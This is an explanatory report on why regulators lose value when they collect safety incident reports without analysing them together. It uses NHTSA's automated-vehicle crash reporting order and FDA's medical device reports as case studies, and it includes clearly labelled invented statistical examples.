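# What is lost when regulators collect safety reports and do not analyse them together

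## Safety reports and what it means to analyse them together

An incident report is a record of an event that caused harm or could have, sent to a public authority or to a programme that several organisations share. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. Airlines, hospitals, railways, drug companies and nuclear plants all work under reporting schemes, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written similar duties for AI developers. Near misses make up most of what there is to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of reporting in nine American industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

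Safety reports may come from company officers, employees, customers, victims or bystanders, who tend to know different things. One study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States found that most reports came from a single central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that others had already filed. Customers mostly complain to the seller. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim quote, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. An authority that waits for the public to write in will miss much of what companies already know.

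Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, distinguish three kinds of reporting. In mandatory reporting, regulations oblige organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. In voluntary reporting, an agency or professional body invites reports and sets guidelines for them. Citizen reporting comes from members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups. Mandatory schemes generally cover severe harm and may penalise organisations that fail to report. Voluntary schemes also cover near misses and hazards, and usually have to offer reporters some protection. The best-known voluntary scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA, the American space agency, runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the reporter's identity, and the regulator, with certain exceptions, cannot use the report to punish anyone. The system has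 received more than two million reports since 1975.

Aggregate analysis means studying many reports together, across companies and over time, to find what no single report shows. *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), the World Health Organization's guidance for health ministries and hospitals, lists underinvestment in analysis, compared with reporting, among the faults that studies of reporting systems have repeatedly found.

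### Three uses of a report

Whether that neglect matters depends on what the report is for. Its most immediate use is to prompt action on the event it describes, such as quarantining a faulty batch, grounding an aircraft or sending an investigator. A single event can teach a great deal if it is investigated thoroughly. After a runaway train of 72 oil tank cars derailed and burned in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in 2013, investigators did not need a database to trace the accident past the brakes and the engine to the railway's safety culture and the regulator's audits.

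A report can also help hold a company to account. *To Err Is Human* (2000), the Institute of Medicine's study of patient safety, puts accountability first among the functions of a reporting system. A single report may be enough for this too, since a regulator can fine a company over one death.

Learning across events is the use of safety reports that needs aggregate analysis. As WHO points out, a report is usually one person's opinion of what went wrong, written within minutes, and a thousand reports may be a thousand such opinions. Reading them together can reveal things that none of the writers could have known, above all clusters of rare events that look like isolated bad luck in each place where they happen. This can be done even with messy material. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a letter in a medical safety journal, describes a research group that drew lessons from more than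 50,000 free-text reports by primary care staff in England and Wales.

Aggregate analysis has a mixed record. WHO considers very large totals of all incident types weak guides to action, useful for little beyond showing broad trends. It sees the most immediate benefit in spotting new, serious kinds of harm, which takes active searching. Health officials and experts from eighteen countries, whom WHO convened in 2016, reported that very few improvements had come from analysing reports. Many of those countries had only begun to build their systems and received few reports, so their experience is better evidence of how hard these systems are to set up than of what they achieve once running.

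The uses also conflict. Wei and Heim found few schemes that pursue both learning and accountability, because a reporter who expects a fine will keep quiet, and the events that would have taught the most go unreported.

### From report to lesson

Safety researchers divide the process of learning from reports in several ways. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, describes one model with five steps: reporting, selecting incidents to investigate, investigating them, spreading the results, and preventing the next accident. *Increasing the Learning Potential from Events* (Drupsteen, Bos and colleagues, 2013) uses thirteen steps in five phases, each building on the results of the previous one. Both models follow individual incidents. An authority that receives reports from many companies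 has more to do between receiving a report and sharing the lesson, so it is useful to divide its work into nine steps: define, collect, read, code, pool, detect, investigate, decide, and send the lesson back.

To *define* a reporting scheme is to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must file it and who will see it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats these as choices any scheme has to specify. A small gap in a definition can leave serious events unreported. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then did not report thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key. Definitions also affect whether anyone can add the reports up later. If a nurse connects the wrong unit of blood and a colleague notices before it flows, WHO calls that a near miss;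 if the blood flows but happens to be compatible, WHO calls it a no-harm incident. Two hospitals that draw this line in different places will produce counts that do not match. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI laws already differ over whether an event without harm counts at all.

*Collecting* safety reports means receiving them, and most schemes receive reports of only a fraction of events. Studies that WHO cites estimate that hospital reporting systems pick up 7–15% of harmful events.

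Somebody then has to read the reports, starting with triage, the first sorting by urgency and importance. The usual obstacle is volume. Staff at one large hospital in the English Midlands file 30,000 reports a year. WHO rejects this excuse because most airlines also collect large numbers of reports and still find the people to investigate most of them.

Analysts *code* a report by assigning it to fixed categories (product, failure, setting, severity) so that they can count it and compare it with others. They *pool* reports by combining the coded reports from different companies and years in one file. Both steps can easily fail when each collector uses its own scheme. The two main public databases of AI incidents classify harm differently, which, according to Dixon and Frase, makes their contents hard to compare. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have together created at least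 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

An analyst can try to *detect* a signal in pooled reports, meaning a pattern strong enough to justify investigation but not to prove a cause. Counts alone are seldom enough. The number of crashes involving a certain car means little without the car's exposure, which is the amount of use in which a crash could have occurred, such as miles driven. Counts also change when people become more or less willing to report. *Incident reporting and patient safety* calls the monthly totals that hospital risk managers produce largely uninformative about anything except that willingness.

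The remaining steps go beyond the reports on file. Someone must *investigate*, because the reports contain first impressions rather than established causes. Someone with authority must *decide* what to change. The lesson must then go *back* to the people who can use it, including those who filed the reports. Drupsteen and colleagues studied two Dutch process plants that registered about 180 and 80 incidents a month. Neither gave reporters systematic feedback. At one, a crew repaired the wrong pipe where the pipework of two plants crossed. Staff had worked out a remedy after an earlier, similar mistake, but nobody had put it in place.

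According to ESReDA, "learning is not effective unless every step is completed". Each case below shows a failure at a different step. For automated vehicle crashes, the problem is asking for comparable reports, and for medical devices it is reading and sorting them. In the General Motors ignition-switch defect, the failure was in detection, and before the 2025 air collision over Washington, it was in acting on near-miss data.

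### An invented example of pooling

A small calculation shows what the pooling step can add. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that six AI developers each expect 0.5 events a year of one particular kind, and that the events occur independently and at a steady rate. The number of events in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, unconnected events. If the expected number is λ, the chance of two or more events in the year is

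1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ).

For one developer, λ is 0.5 and the chance of at least two events is about 9%. For a file that pools reports from all six developers, λ is 3 and the chance is about 80%. An analyst needs at least two events to compare before asking whether they share a cause.

Each company has a 9% chance of seeing a pair, but the chance that at least one of the six does is 1 − 0.91^6, or about 43%. A fair comparison sets the 80% against both figures. The same assumptions give the average wait for a second event.

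| Who is watching | Chance of two or more events in a year | Average wait for a second event |
|---|---|---|
| One given developer | 9% | 4 years |
| Whichever of the six sees two first | 43% | 15 months |
| The pooled file | 80% | 8 months |

Pooling helps a good deal, though it is not the only route to discovery. In about 37 years out of a hundred, the pair of events appears only in the pooled file because the two events involved different companies. Even when one developer sees both events, it learns something about its own product but cannot tell whether the other five companies' products have the same flaw.

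The advantage also depends on the earlier steps. If coders put half of the events into the wrong category, λ for the pooled file effectively falls to 1.5, and the chance of finding at least two together drops to 44%. This is almost the same chance the six companies would have had if each had watched only its own events. A pair is also not a signal by itself, because a file with an expected three events a year will usually contain at least two. Analysts need exposure data to tell whether three is a lot.

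### What can be lost

The first loss is late detection. The right-hand column of the table gives the delay in months and years, during which the same event keeps happening to people. The second loss is that companies do not learn from one another, so each fixes the problem only after having its own accident.

False reassurance is a less visible loss. Few reports may mean that a product is safe or that people have stopped reporting, and an organisation that never examines its reports cannot tell which. ESReDA describes managers who take pride in a low incident rate that results from under-reporting. If nobody codes the reports and records exposure while a technology is young, a regulator who wants to know ten years later whether a new model is worse than the old one has no baseline for comparison. Analysts can sometimes reconstruct the figures, but they cannot recover mileage from forms that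 had no field for it.

Finally, people stop reporting. Workers who hear nothing back come to see the system as what ESReDA calls a "black hole" and doubt that their time was well spent. Charles Billings, who founded the aviation reporting system at NASA, believed that pilots reported because they wanted flying to be safer and trusted the system to use what they sent. American railways copied his design, but only 23 of some 800 companies joined, and Wei and Heim report that some of those withdrew because they thought the scheme ineffective. Each reporter who leaves makes the other losses worse, because there are fewer reports to analyse and analysts can infer less from the absence of reports about a hazard.

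To prove that something was lost because reports were not analysed together, one has to show that the reports held the relevant information at the time, that an analysis feasible then would have found it, and that somebody could have acted on the result. An accident that follows a series of unread reports is not enough proof, because hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were.

### What an unread report can still do

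Reporting duties can plausibly work even when nobody analyses the reports. They may deter carelessness. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the prospect of reporting made firms more careful. The duty may also make a company investigate itself, since it has to find out what happened before it can report it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that reporting of widespread or critical problems will lead some companies to fix them unprompted. A dated report also gives a court, or an injured person's lawyer, a legal record of what the company knew and when.

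These benefits are a reason for a regulator to keep collecting reports even if it has no analysts. But the breach study does not show that unread reports deter. Attorneys general can read the reports they receive and can sue, and companies presumably took that into account. A reporting duty might not deter anyone if the reports plainly went unopened for years. The legal record also has a drawback, because firms that fear lawsuits may write less down. The authority that holds the record can be held accountable for what is in it too. WHO warns that after a preventable death, the press and public may ask "Did you already know about this?", and the larger the collection of reports, the harder it is for officials to answer for everything in it.

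## Asking for comparable reports of automated vehicle crashes

The wording of a crash-reporting rule determines much of what a regulator can learn from the reports. American rules on automated vehicles are a good example to study because the regulator publishes the reports, its staff have analysed some of them, and outside researchers have tried to analyse them further.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. Before then, it had few sources of prompt crash notices, and these varied by manufacturer, according to its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

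### Who must report, and what

The order covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed at the same time, but the human driver must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system, Levels 3 to 5 on the same scale, does all the driving, usually only on certain roads or in certain conditions. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is Level 4.

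NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, requires reports only from companies that NHTSA names and serves with the order. There are currently 106, including carmakers, equipment makers and robotaxi operators. The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A vehicle that touches nothing still counts as part of a crash if its braking or steering contributed to somebody else's impact. The deadline runs from when a company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from a sensor message, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts.

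The order applies if the system was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without this margin, a crash would count as the human driver's whenever the driver took the wheel just before impact. However, the margin also brings in crashes in which a person had been driving for nearly half a minute.

What a company must report, and how fast, depends on the technology and the severity.

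| Result of the crash | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
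| Smaller damage; the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage; another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

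### What changed in June 2025

FleetOwner, a trucking magazine, reported in 2021 that companies had to notify NHTSA of the most serious crashes within 24 hours. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, gives them five days. It also introduced the $1,000 threshold, removed some fields from the form, and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash when they have nothing different to add. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes.

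*Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's reply to public comments on the order, explains why the agency trimmed the reporting requirements. NHTSA wrote that it had learned from thousands of reports that minor "fender benders" seldom yield anything it can act on. The threshold filters out many cases in which another car bumped a stationary robotaxi.

A fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 may reflect the new reporting threshold rather than better driving, so it is safest to treat that month as the start of a new series. Deaths and airbag deployments are easier to compare across the change, because companies had to report them both before and after. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. A missing monthly report used to be a breach of the order, but now it can mean either that nothing happened or that the company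 failed to file.

### What the regulator has done with the reports

NHTSA has analysed this file only in part. It uses the reports mainly to find defects in particular products, and it has published counts but not crash rates.

The search for defects has produced results. NHTSA credits the driver assistance reports with informing numerous investigations. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, whose automated cars had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles and failed to stop for slow or stationary ones. The Machine Record's registry entry, *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, records that a recall of 223 vehicles followed in August. Only one crash involved an injury, which was minor, but the crashes were enough to act on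 because they resembled one another.

The fullest analysis of the whole file is *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), which a member of NHTSA's staff presented at an industry meeting in January. It covers 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been running within the 30 seconds before impact. Analysts from several disciplines read the written accounts alongside the coded fields. They assigned each crash a type and noted the location, the vehicle's movement beforehand, who had the right of way and whether a safety driver was on board. The findings below concern the 1,437 vehicles that were cars or other light vehicles.

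| Crash type | Share of light-vehicle crashes | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 31% | Another vehicle ran into the automated one (97%) |
| Sideswipe or angle, same direction | 21% | Another vehicle struck the automated one (94%) |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 20% | Another vehicle reversed into the automated one (67%) |
| Forward impact, no other moving vehicle | 10% | The automated vehicle hit a stationary object or similar (77%) |

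In about 60% of the crashes with the system in control, the automated vehicle was stationary. This does not show who was to blame, because a car that stops where drivers do not expect it to can also be hit from behind. NHTSA accepts that the technology can contribute to a crash while the vehicle is stationary.

The tables also contain a result that the presentation does not highlight. In rear-end and sideswipe crashes without a safety driver, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 14 of 504 cases, or about 3%. When a safety driver had deliberately taken over before impact, it was the striking vehicle in 14 of 45, or 31%. These figures show that the 30-second rule brings in a different kind of crash, which a rule limited to the moment of impact would leave out. They cannot show that people drive worse than the software, because safety drivers take over when something is already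 going wrong.

Wiacek's counts cannot show whether automated vehicles are becoming safer. They rise from 65 light-vehicle crashes in the second half of 2021 to 495 in 2024 and 434 in the first half of 2025. Over the same years, the share of these crashes with no safety driver on board rose from 5% to 89%. Companies were putting many more driverless cars on the road, and crashes could have grown faster or slower than the amount of driving. The presentation also gives no breakdown by company or injury severity.

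### From counts to rates

An analyst turns a crash count into a rate by dividing it by exposure, which for cars usually means miles driven. The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, points out that companies also do not have to disclose whether a human was driving during those miles.

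An invented example shows how much this matters. Two companies report their crashes for the same year.

| | Crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40 | 50 million | 0.8 | 0.57 to 1.09 |
| Company B | 10 | 5 million | 2.0 | 0.96 to 3.68 |

Company A has four times as many crashes as company B, but company B's cars crash two and a half times as often per mile.

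The interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, a count of 40 is compatible with a long-run average between 28.6 and 54.5, and a count of 10 is compatible with an average between 4.8 and 18.4. Dividing those limits by the miles gives the intervals in the last column. Company B's interval is much wider because it is based on only ten crashes.

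Comparing the companies directly is better than checking whether their intervals overlap. The intervals do overlap slightly, between 0.96 and 1.09, but the rates could be equal only if one were near the top of its interval and the other near the bottom. Company B drove one eleventh of the total miles, so if the underlying rates were equal, it should have had about 4.5 of the 50 crashes. The chance of its having ten or more would be about 1.3%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from roughly 1.1 to 5.1, so company B's rate is probably higher, but it could be only slightly higher or about five times as high.

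Even comparing crashes per mile assumes that the miles are alike. A company that drives in quiet suburbs should have fewer crashes per mile than one that drives downtown, whatever the quality of its software. An analyst therefore needs mileage by place, and ideally by road type and time of day.

NHTSA tells users of its data that it has not adjusted the counts for exposure. When commenters proposed in 2026 that it collect mileage, it refused. It replied that the order is an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can obtain mileage later, during an investigation. This works when the crashes themselves look odd, as Avride's did, but less well when a product's crashes are ordinary and too frequent, because the regulator would need the mileage to suspect a problem. Without mileage in the federal data, outsiders also cannot check companies'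 claims about their crash rates, such as Avride's response to the investigation that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage.

### Reports that do not match

Adding mileage would not by itself make the reports comparable, because the crash counts also have faults. Some crashes appear more than once, since a company may file an initial report and several updates, and a second company may report the same event if it has different information. NHTSA adds an identifier that links reports of the same incident, but warns that it may be missing or wrong where a company has entered details such as the vehicle number incorrectly. Companies have also mislabelled driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa. In comments to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research body funded by car insurers, proposed as a test of quality that a researcher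 should be able to download the latest file, run a program and get usable results. It wrote that this is impossible with the present file.

Companies can also withhold three fields from the public by claiming confidentiality: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system is designed for, and the narrative, which is the written account of the crash. NHTSA still sees the full text, so its own search for defects is unaffected, but outside analysts can often learn only from the narrative whether "minor damage" meant a scratched bumper or a broken window. Consumer Reports argued in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

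A harder problem is that some companies learn of far more crashes than others. Robotaxi operators own their vehicles and receive detailed data from many sensors. Driver assistance is mostly in private cars, and a manufacturer that receives little data from its cars may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company with good data links may therefore report more crashes simply because it detects more. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal accident investigators contacted it. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate its system, not to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any company that can monitor its vehicles to find and report their crashes.

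The effect on a comparison can be large. If company B in the example above hears of only half its crashes, its true rate is 4.0 per million miles, and the gap between the companies is twice the reported gap. Requiring a company to report only the crashes it knows about also gives it a reason not to look for others.

Some reports also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, its standard procedure for checking compliance with the law, into Tesla's reporting. According to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, although the order then in force required most of them within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. The document lists about 120 reports, many of which arrived in a single batch and others one at a time. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection,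 which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to establish the cause of the delays, whether other reports were still missing and whether those filed were complete.

Late reports make recent months look safer than they were, and reports filed in a batch can look like a sudden cluster of crashes if the analyst counts by filing date. The public file gives both the month of the crash and the date of the report, so an analyst can measure each company's usual delay and wait to judge months for which reports are still arriving.

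### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles instead required companies that tested automated vehicles on public roads to report every year how often the automation had disengaged and how many miles the vehicles had driven. A disengagement counted if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take over at once. California therefore had the exposure data that the federal order lacks, and anyone could rank the companies by dividing miles by disengagements.

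The rankings meant little because each company decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety. A cautious company that told its drivers to intervene early, and counted every intervention, looked worse than one that excluded precautionary takeovers. Companies also chose where to test, and easy roads produce few disengagements. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, reported 110 in about 1.45 million. Baidu therefore ranked higher, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement to Waymo's 13,000. Even if both had counted in the same way, Baidu's six disengagements are compatible with a true average anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, a range that includes Waymo's figure.

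A published ranking also gave companies a reason to discourage drivers from taking over. In 2025 the department proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of narrower events, such as system failures that affect the driving, vehicles stuck in the road and hard braking. A vehicle can log hard braking whenever it exceeds a fixed limit, which leaves the company less discretion over what to report.

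California also collects reports of crashes that cause any amount of damage. Many describe collisions too minor for a human driver to report to the police, so the state's crash counts are no easier to compare with those of ordinary cars than the federal counts are.

### An outside study that supplied the miles

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study published in July, shows what can be learned from the federal crash reports once mileage is added. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and updates its safety figures on the federal reporting schedule. The researchers combined that mileage with the crash reports. For human drivers, they took crashes from state police databases and mileage from the Federal Highway Administration.

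Most of the work went into making the crashes comparable. The researchers first discarded 25% of the separate federal records they examined because the event had not happened on a public road, a person had been driving, or there had been no crash. They then read the narratives of the remaining incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of these met that standard, including the doubtful cases, which left about one in six of the records examined.

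Over some 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues also found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven ones. Raw counts such as Wiacek's, in which other vehicles do nearly all the hitting, might suggest instead that robotaxis attract rear-end collisions.

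The result covers one company, which supplied its own mileage, and depends on the researchers' judgement of what a reasonable person would report. That judgement probably understates Waymo's advantage, since people fail to report many crashes that they should. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, its summary of the study, puts Waymo's crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. A rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles over 50 million miles implies only about 64 crashes, so figures for single cities are bound to be imprecise.

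Nobody can repeat this analysis for a company that keeps its mileage private. Teoh and colleagues also call their method unsustainable as fleets grow, because people have to read every narrative. IIHS concluded that the federal system is inadequate for tracking a large expansion of automated driving, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

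### The 2026 dispute over the order

Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect this kind of information, and NHTSA's last approval ran for three years from March 2023. In March 2026 the agency invited comments on a renewal and received fourteen, most of them in favour.

IIHS supported the order but wanted it redesigned so that researchers could use it. It asked for monthly mileage by location in a standard form, one up-to-date record per crash, and an end to the redaction of whole narratives. It also wanted companies to code the type of damage and the level of automation in use just before impact. Consumer Reports backed a three-year extension and concentrated on redactions and the notice rule.

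The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers, objected to continuing the order in its present form. NHTSA had estimated that companies would make 9,574 filings a year at two hours each, or about 19,200 hours. The Alliance answered that the main burden is checking whether each crash a company hears about qualifies. To show the scale, it cited the average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year that manufacturers had submitted under NHTSA's separate early warning rules. Driver assistance that steers while the driver's hands stay on the wheel was available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025, so the work grows with ordinary car sales. The Alliance argued that a scheme of this size needs a proper regulation, and asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 driver assistance from the order altogether.

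The Alliance has a point about screening costs, which NHTSA's estimate hardly addresses. But dropping Level 2 driver assistance from the reporting requirement to reduce those costs would lose too much information. NHTSA expects about 3,700 first reports a year on these systems, all from crashes in which an airbag deployed, someone went to hospital or died, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian or similar road user. Consumer complaints, which the Alliance offers as a substitute, come only from owners who know or suspect that the system played a part.

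IIHS and the Alliance both complained that the data lack mileage. IIHS wanted NHTSA to collect it, whereas the Alliance cited its absence as a reason to doubt the data's value and did not offer to supply it. They agreed more about minor crashes. IIHS argued that matching the criteria to what human drivers report to the police would greatly reduce the number of reports, and suggested a shorter procedure for minor crashes if NHTSA still wanted those reports to find defects. The Alliance wanted to exclude minor damage, and noted that a small knock to a car full of sensors can easily cost more than $1,000. A dollar threshold is a problem for analysts too, because it includes gentler impacts for robotaxis than for ordinary cars. Coding the type of damage, as IIHS proposed, would let analysts correct for this.

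The Alliance also asked NHTSA to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with European practice. NHTSA declined because drivers need time to take over and may be confused about who is in control. It added that a change could make new reports hard to compare with old ones. Wiacek's tables do not record how long before impact each driver took over, so they cannot show how many crashes a five-second rule would exclude.

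In May 2026 NHTSA announced that it would keep the order as it was. It declined to collect mileage or near misses, largely because of the burden on companies. The order still does not require a report when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without causing a collision, so NHTSA has to learn of such events by other means. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that in July the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles.

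NHTSA asked the Office of Management and Budget for a three-year renewal. The order itself runs until April 2028. NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation and has invited further data and research on the 30-second rule for that purpose.

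## Reading and sorting medical device reports

NHTSA's analysts could read the account of every automated driving crash over four years because there were only 1,493 of them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, receives about that many device reports every six or seven hours. Its reporting rules cover malfunctions as well as deaths and injuries, and its forms include coded fields as well as a narrative. But auditors have found more than once that FDA does not keep up with reading the reports.

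### Who must report, and to whom

Manufacturers have had to report device problems to FDA since 1984. In 1990 Congress extended the duty to hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities that use devices, because these facilities rarely reported problems voluntarily. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) gives the deadlines for reporting.

| Who reports | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions |
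|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To FDA within 30 days | To FDA within 30 days | To FDA within 30 days, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| Hospital or other facility | To FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | To the manufacturer within 10 working days (to FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | No duty |

A manufacturer has only five working days to report a problem if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily, but few do. In 2007 manufacturers filed 94% of all reports. The malfunctions that manufacturers must report are a kind of near miss.

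The reports go into a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which has been open to the public since 1999. According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, an entry can include the make and model, codes for the device problem and the patient's injury, and the narrative. If a hospital, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, MAUDE holds three records of it. In March 2026 FDA launched a single system for all the products it regulates, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, and AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters* said it would replace MAUDE in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the new system does not change what companies must report.

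### The 1997 audit

The 1990 act required Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), to check whether hospitals were complying. The auditors analysed FDA's data for 1987 to 1995, interviewed officials and twelve outside organisations, and followed 30 reports through the agency. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) concluded that the system was not providing the early warning Congress had intended.

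Manufacturers sent about 19,000 reports a year from 1987 to 1990, and more than 70,000 a year over the next four years. Breast implants alone accounted for nearly a third of manufacturers' reports between 1992 and 1994. FDA handled reports of deaths and serious injuries first, and a backlog of about 48,900 malfunction reports built up between March 1994 and April 1995. Many of them did not enter the database until 1996. FDA replied that it had screened the backlog for urgent hazards and that public health had not suffered. Screening can catch a report that is alarming by itself, but to see that an unremarkable report is the twentieth of its kind, an analyst needs the other nineteen in the same file.

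Fifteen analysts, fourteen of them nurses, reviewed the reports. FDA received about 100,000 reports in 1995, so if each analyst worked 1,800 hours a year, they had about 16 minutes per report. That was tight but not impossible, given that it also had to cover letters to hospitals and requests for inspections. The backlog formed before the reports reached the analysts, and FDA blamed it on the surge in breast implant reports and a lack of money for the contractor that entered reports into the computer.

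Of the 30 reports GAO's auditors followed, 29 gave neither a final cause nor any corrective action. An FDA analyst then reviewed them with the auditors. In 16 cases FDA still did not know the cause, and in another 12 an analyst had looked at the report when it arrived and recorded nothing further. An official said that analysts in the early 1980s had closed each case with a conclusion about its cause, but that this took too much time. Thirty reports are too few to measure how often FDA followed up, and GAO used them only as illustrations.

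FDA also had successes. It linked a quarter of its recalls from 1985 to 1995 to incident reports. Between January 1990 and June 1995 it received 102 reports of patients trapped in hospital beds, 68 of whom died. By reading the reports together, FDA found that headboards, footboards and mattresses were involved as well as side rails, and that most of the patients were elderly people who were confused, restless or had poor muscle control. It sent out 94,000 copies of a safety alert in August 1995, but that was more than five years after the first of those reports.

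### The 2009 review

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), FDA's parent department, reviewed the system again in 2009, covering reports from 2003 to 2007. Its staff used MAUDE, other FDA files and interviews with analysts and senior officials. They did not check whether the reports were accurate or estimate how many events went unreported, according to Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient*. In a later summary, HHS OIG (2010) said that FDA's device centre did not use the reports systematically to detect and address safety concerns.

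The number of reports had doubled, from 72,866 in 2003 to 150,210 in 2007. HealthLeaders Media's *FDA Review of Adverse Events Caused By Medical Devices Is Inadequate* (2009) reported that analysts read fewer than a third within 30 days and fewer than half within 60. FDA assigned only 10% of malfunction reports to an analyst, according to the review as quoted in Shapiro's *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform* (2010), an industry lawyer's argument for collecting less. Shapiro also quotes the figures for the urgent five-day reports, of which analysts read fewer than 1% within five days of receipt from 2003 to 2006 and 6% in 2007.

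The number of urgent reports cannot explain the delay in handling them. Manufacturers sent only 54 five-day reports in 2007, and one person spending an hour on each would have finished them in under two weeks. FDA needed a dependable way to pick out the urgent reports and get them to someone who would read them, and hiring more readers would not have provided that.

The review found that analysts recorded few of their follow-up actions, and that the device centre had no established way to record which inspections had resulted from a report. According to Health Imaging, the files for 5% of on-site inspections between 2000 and 2003 cited a report number. Shapiro concedes that FDA may have done more than it wrote down. But without fuller records, it could not work out which kinds of report had led to something useful, and so which kinds its analysts should read first.

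Many reports were also hard to use. According to the Institute of Medicine, half of the reports manufacturers filed in 2007 lacked identifying details such as the model number, and 11% did not describe the event. An analyst has to contact the company before coding such a report, which takes far longer than reading it.

FDA agreed with the inspector general's recommendations and promised a written protocol for reviewing reports. It also expected a new database by the end of 2010 to improve follow-up records, according to FDAnews' *CDRH Working on MDR Protocol in Response to OIG Evaluation*. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine judged that there were still more reports than the system could handle.

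### Two million reports a year

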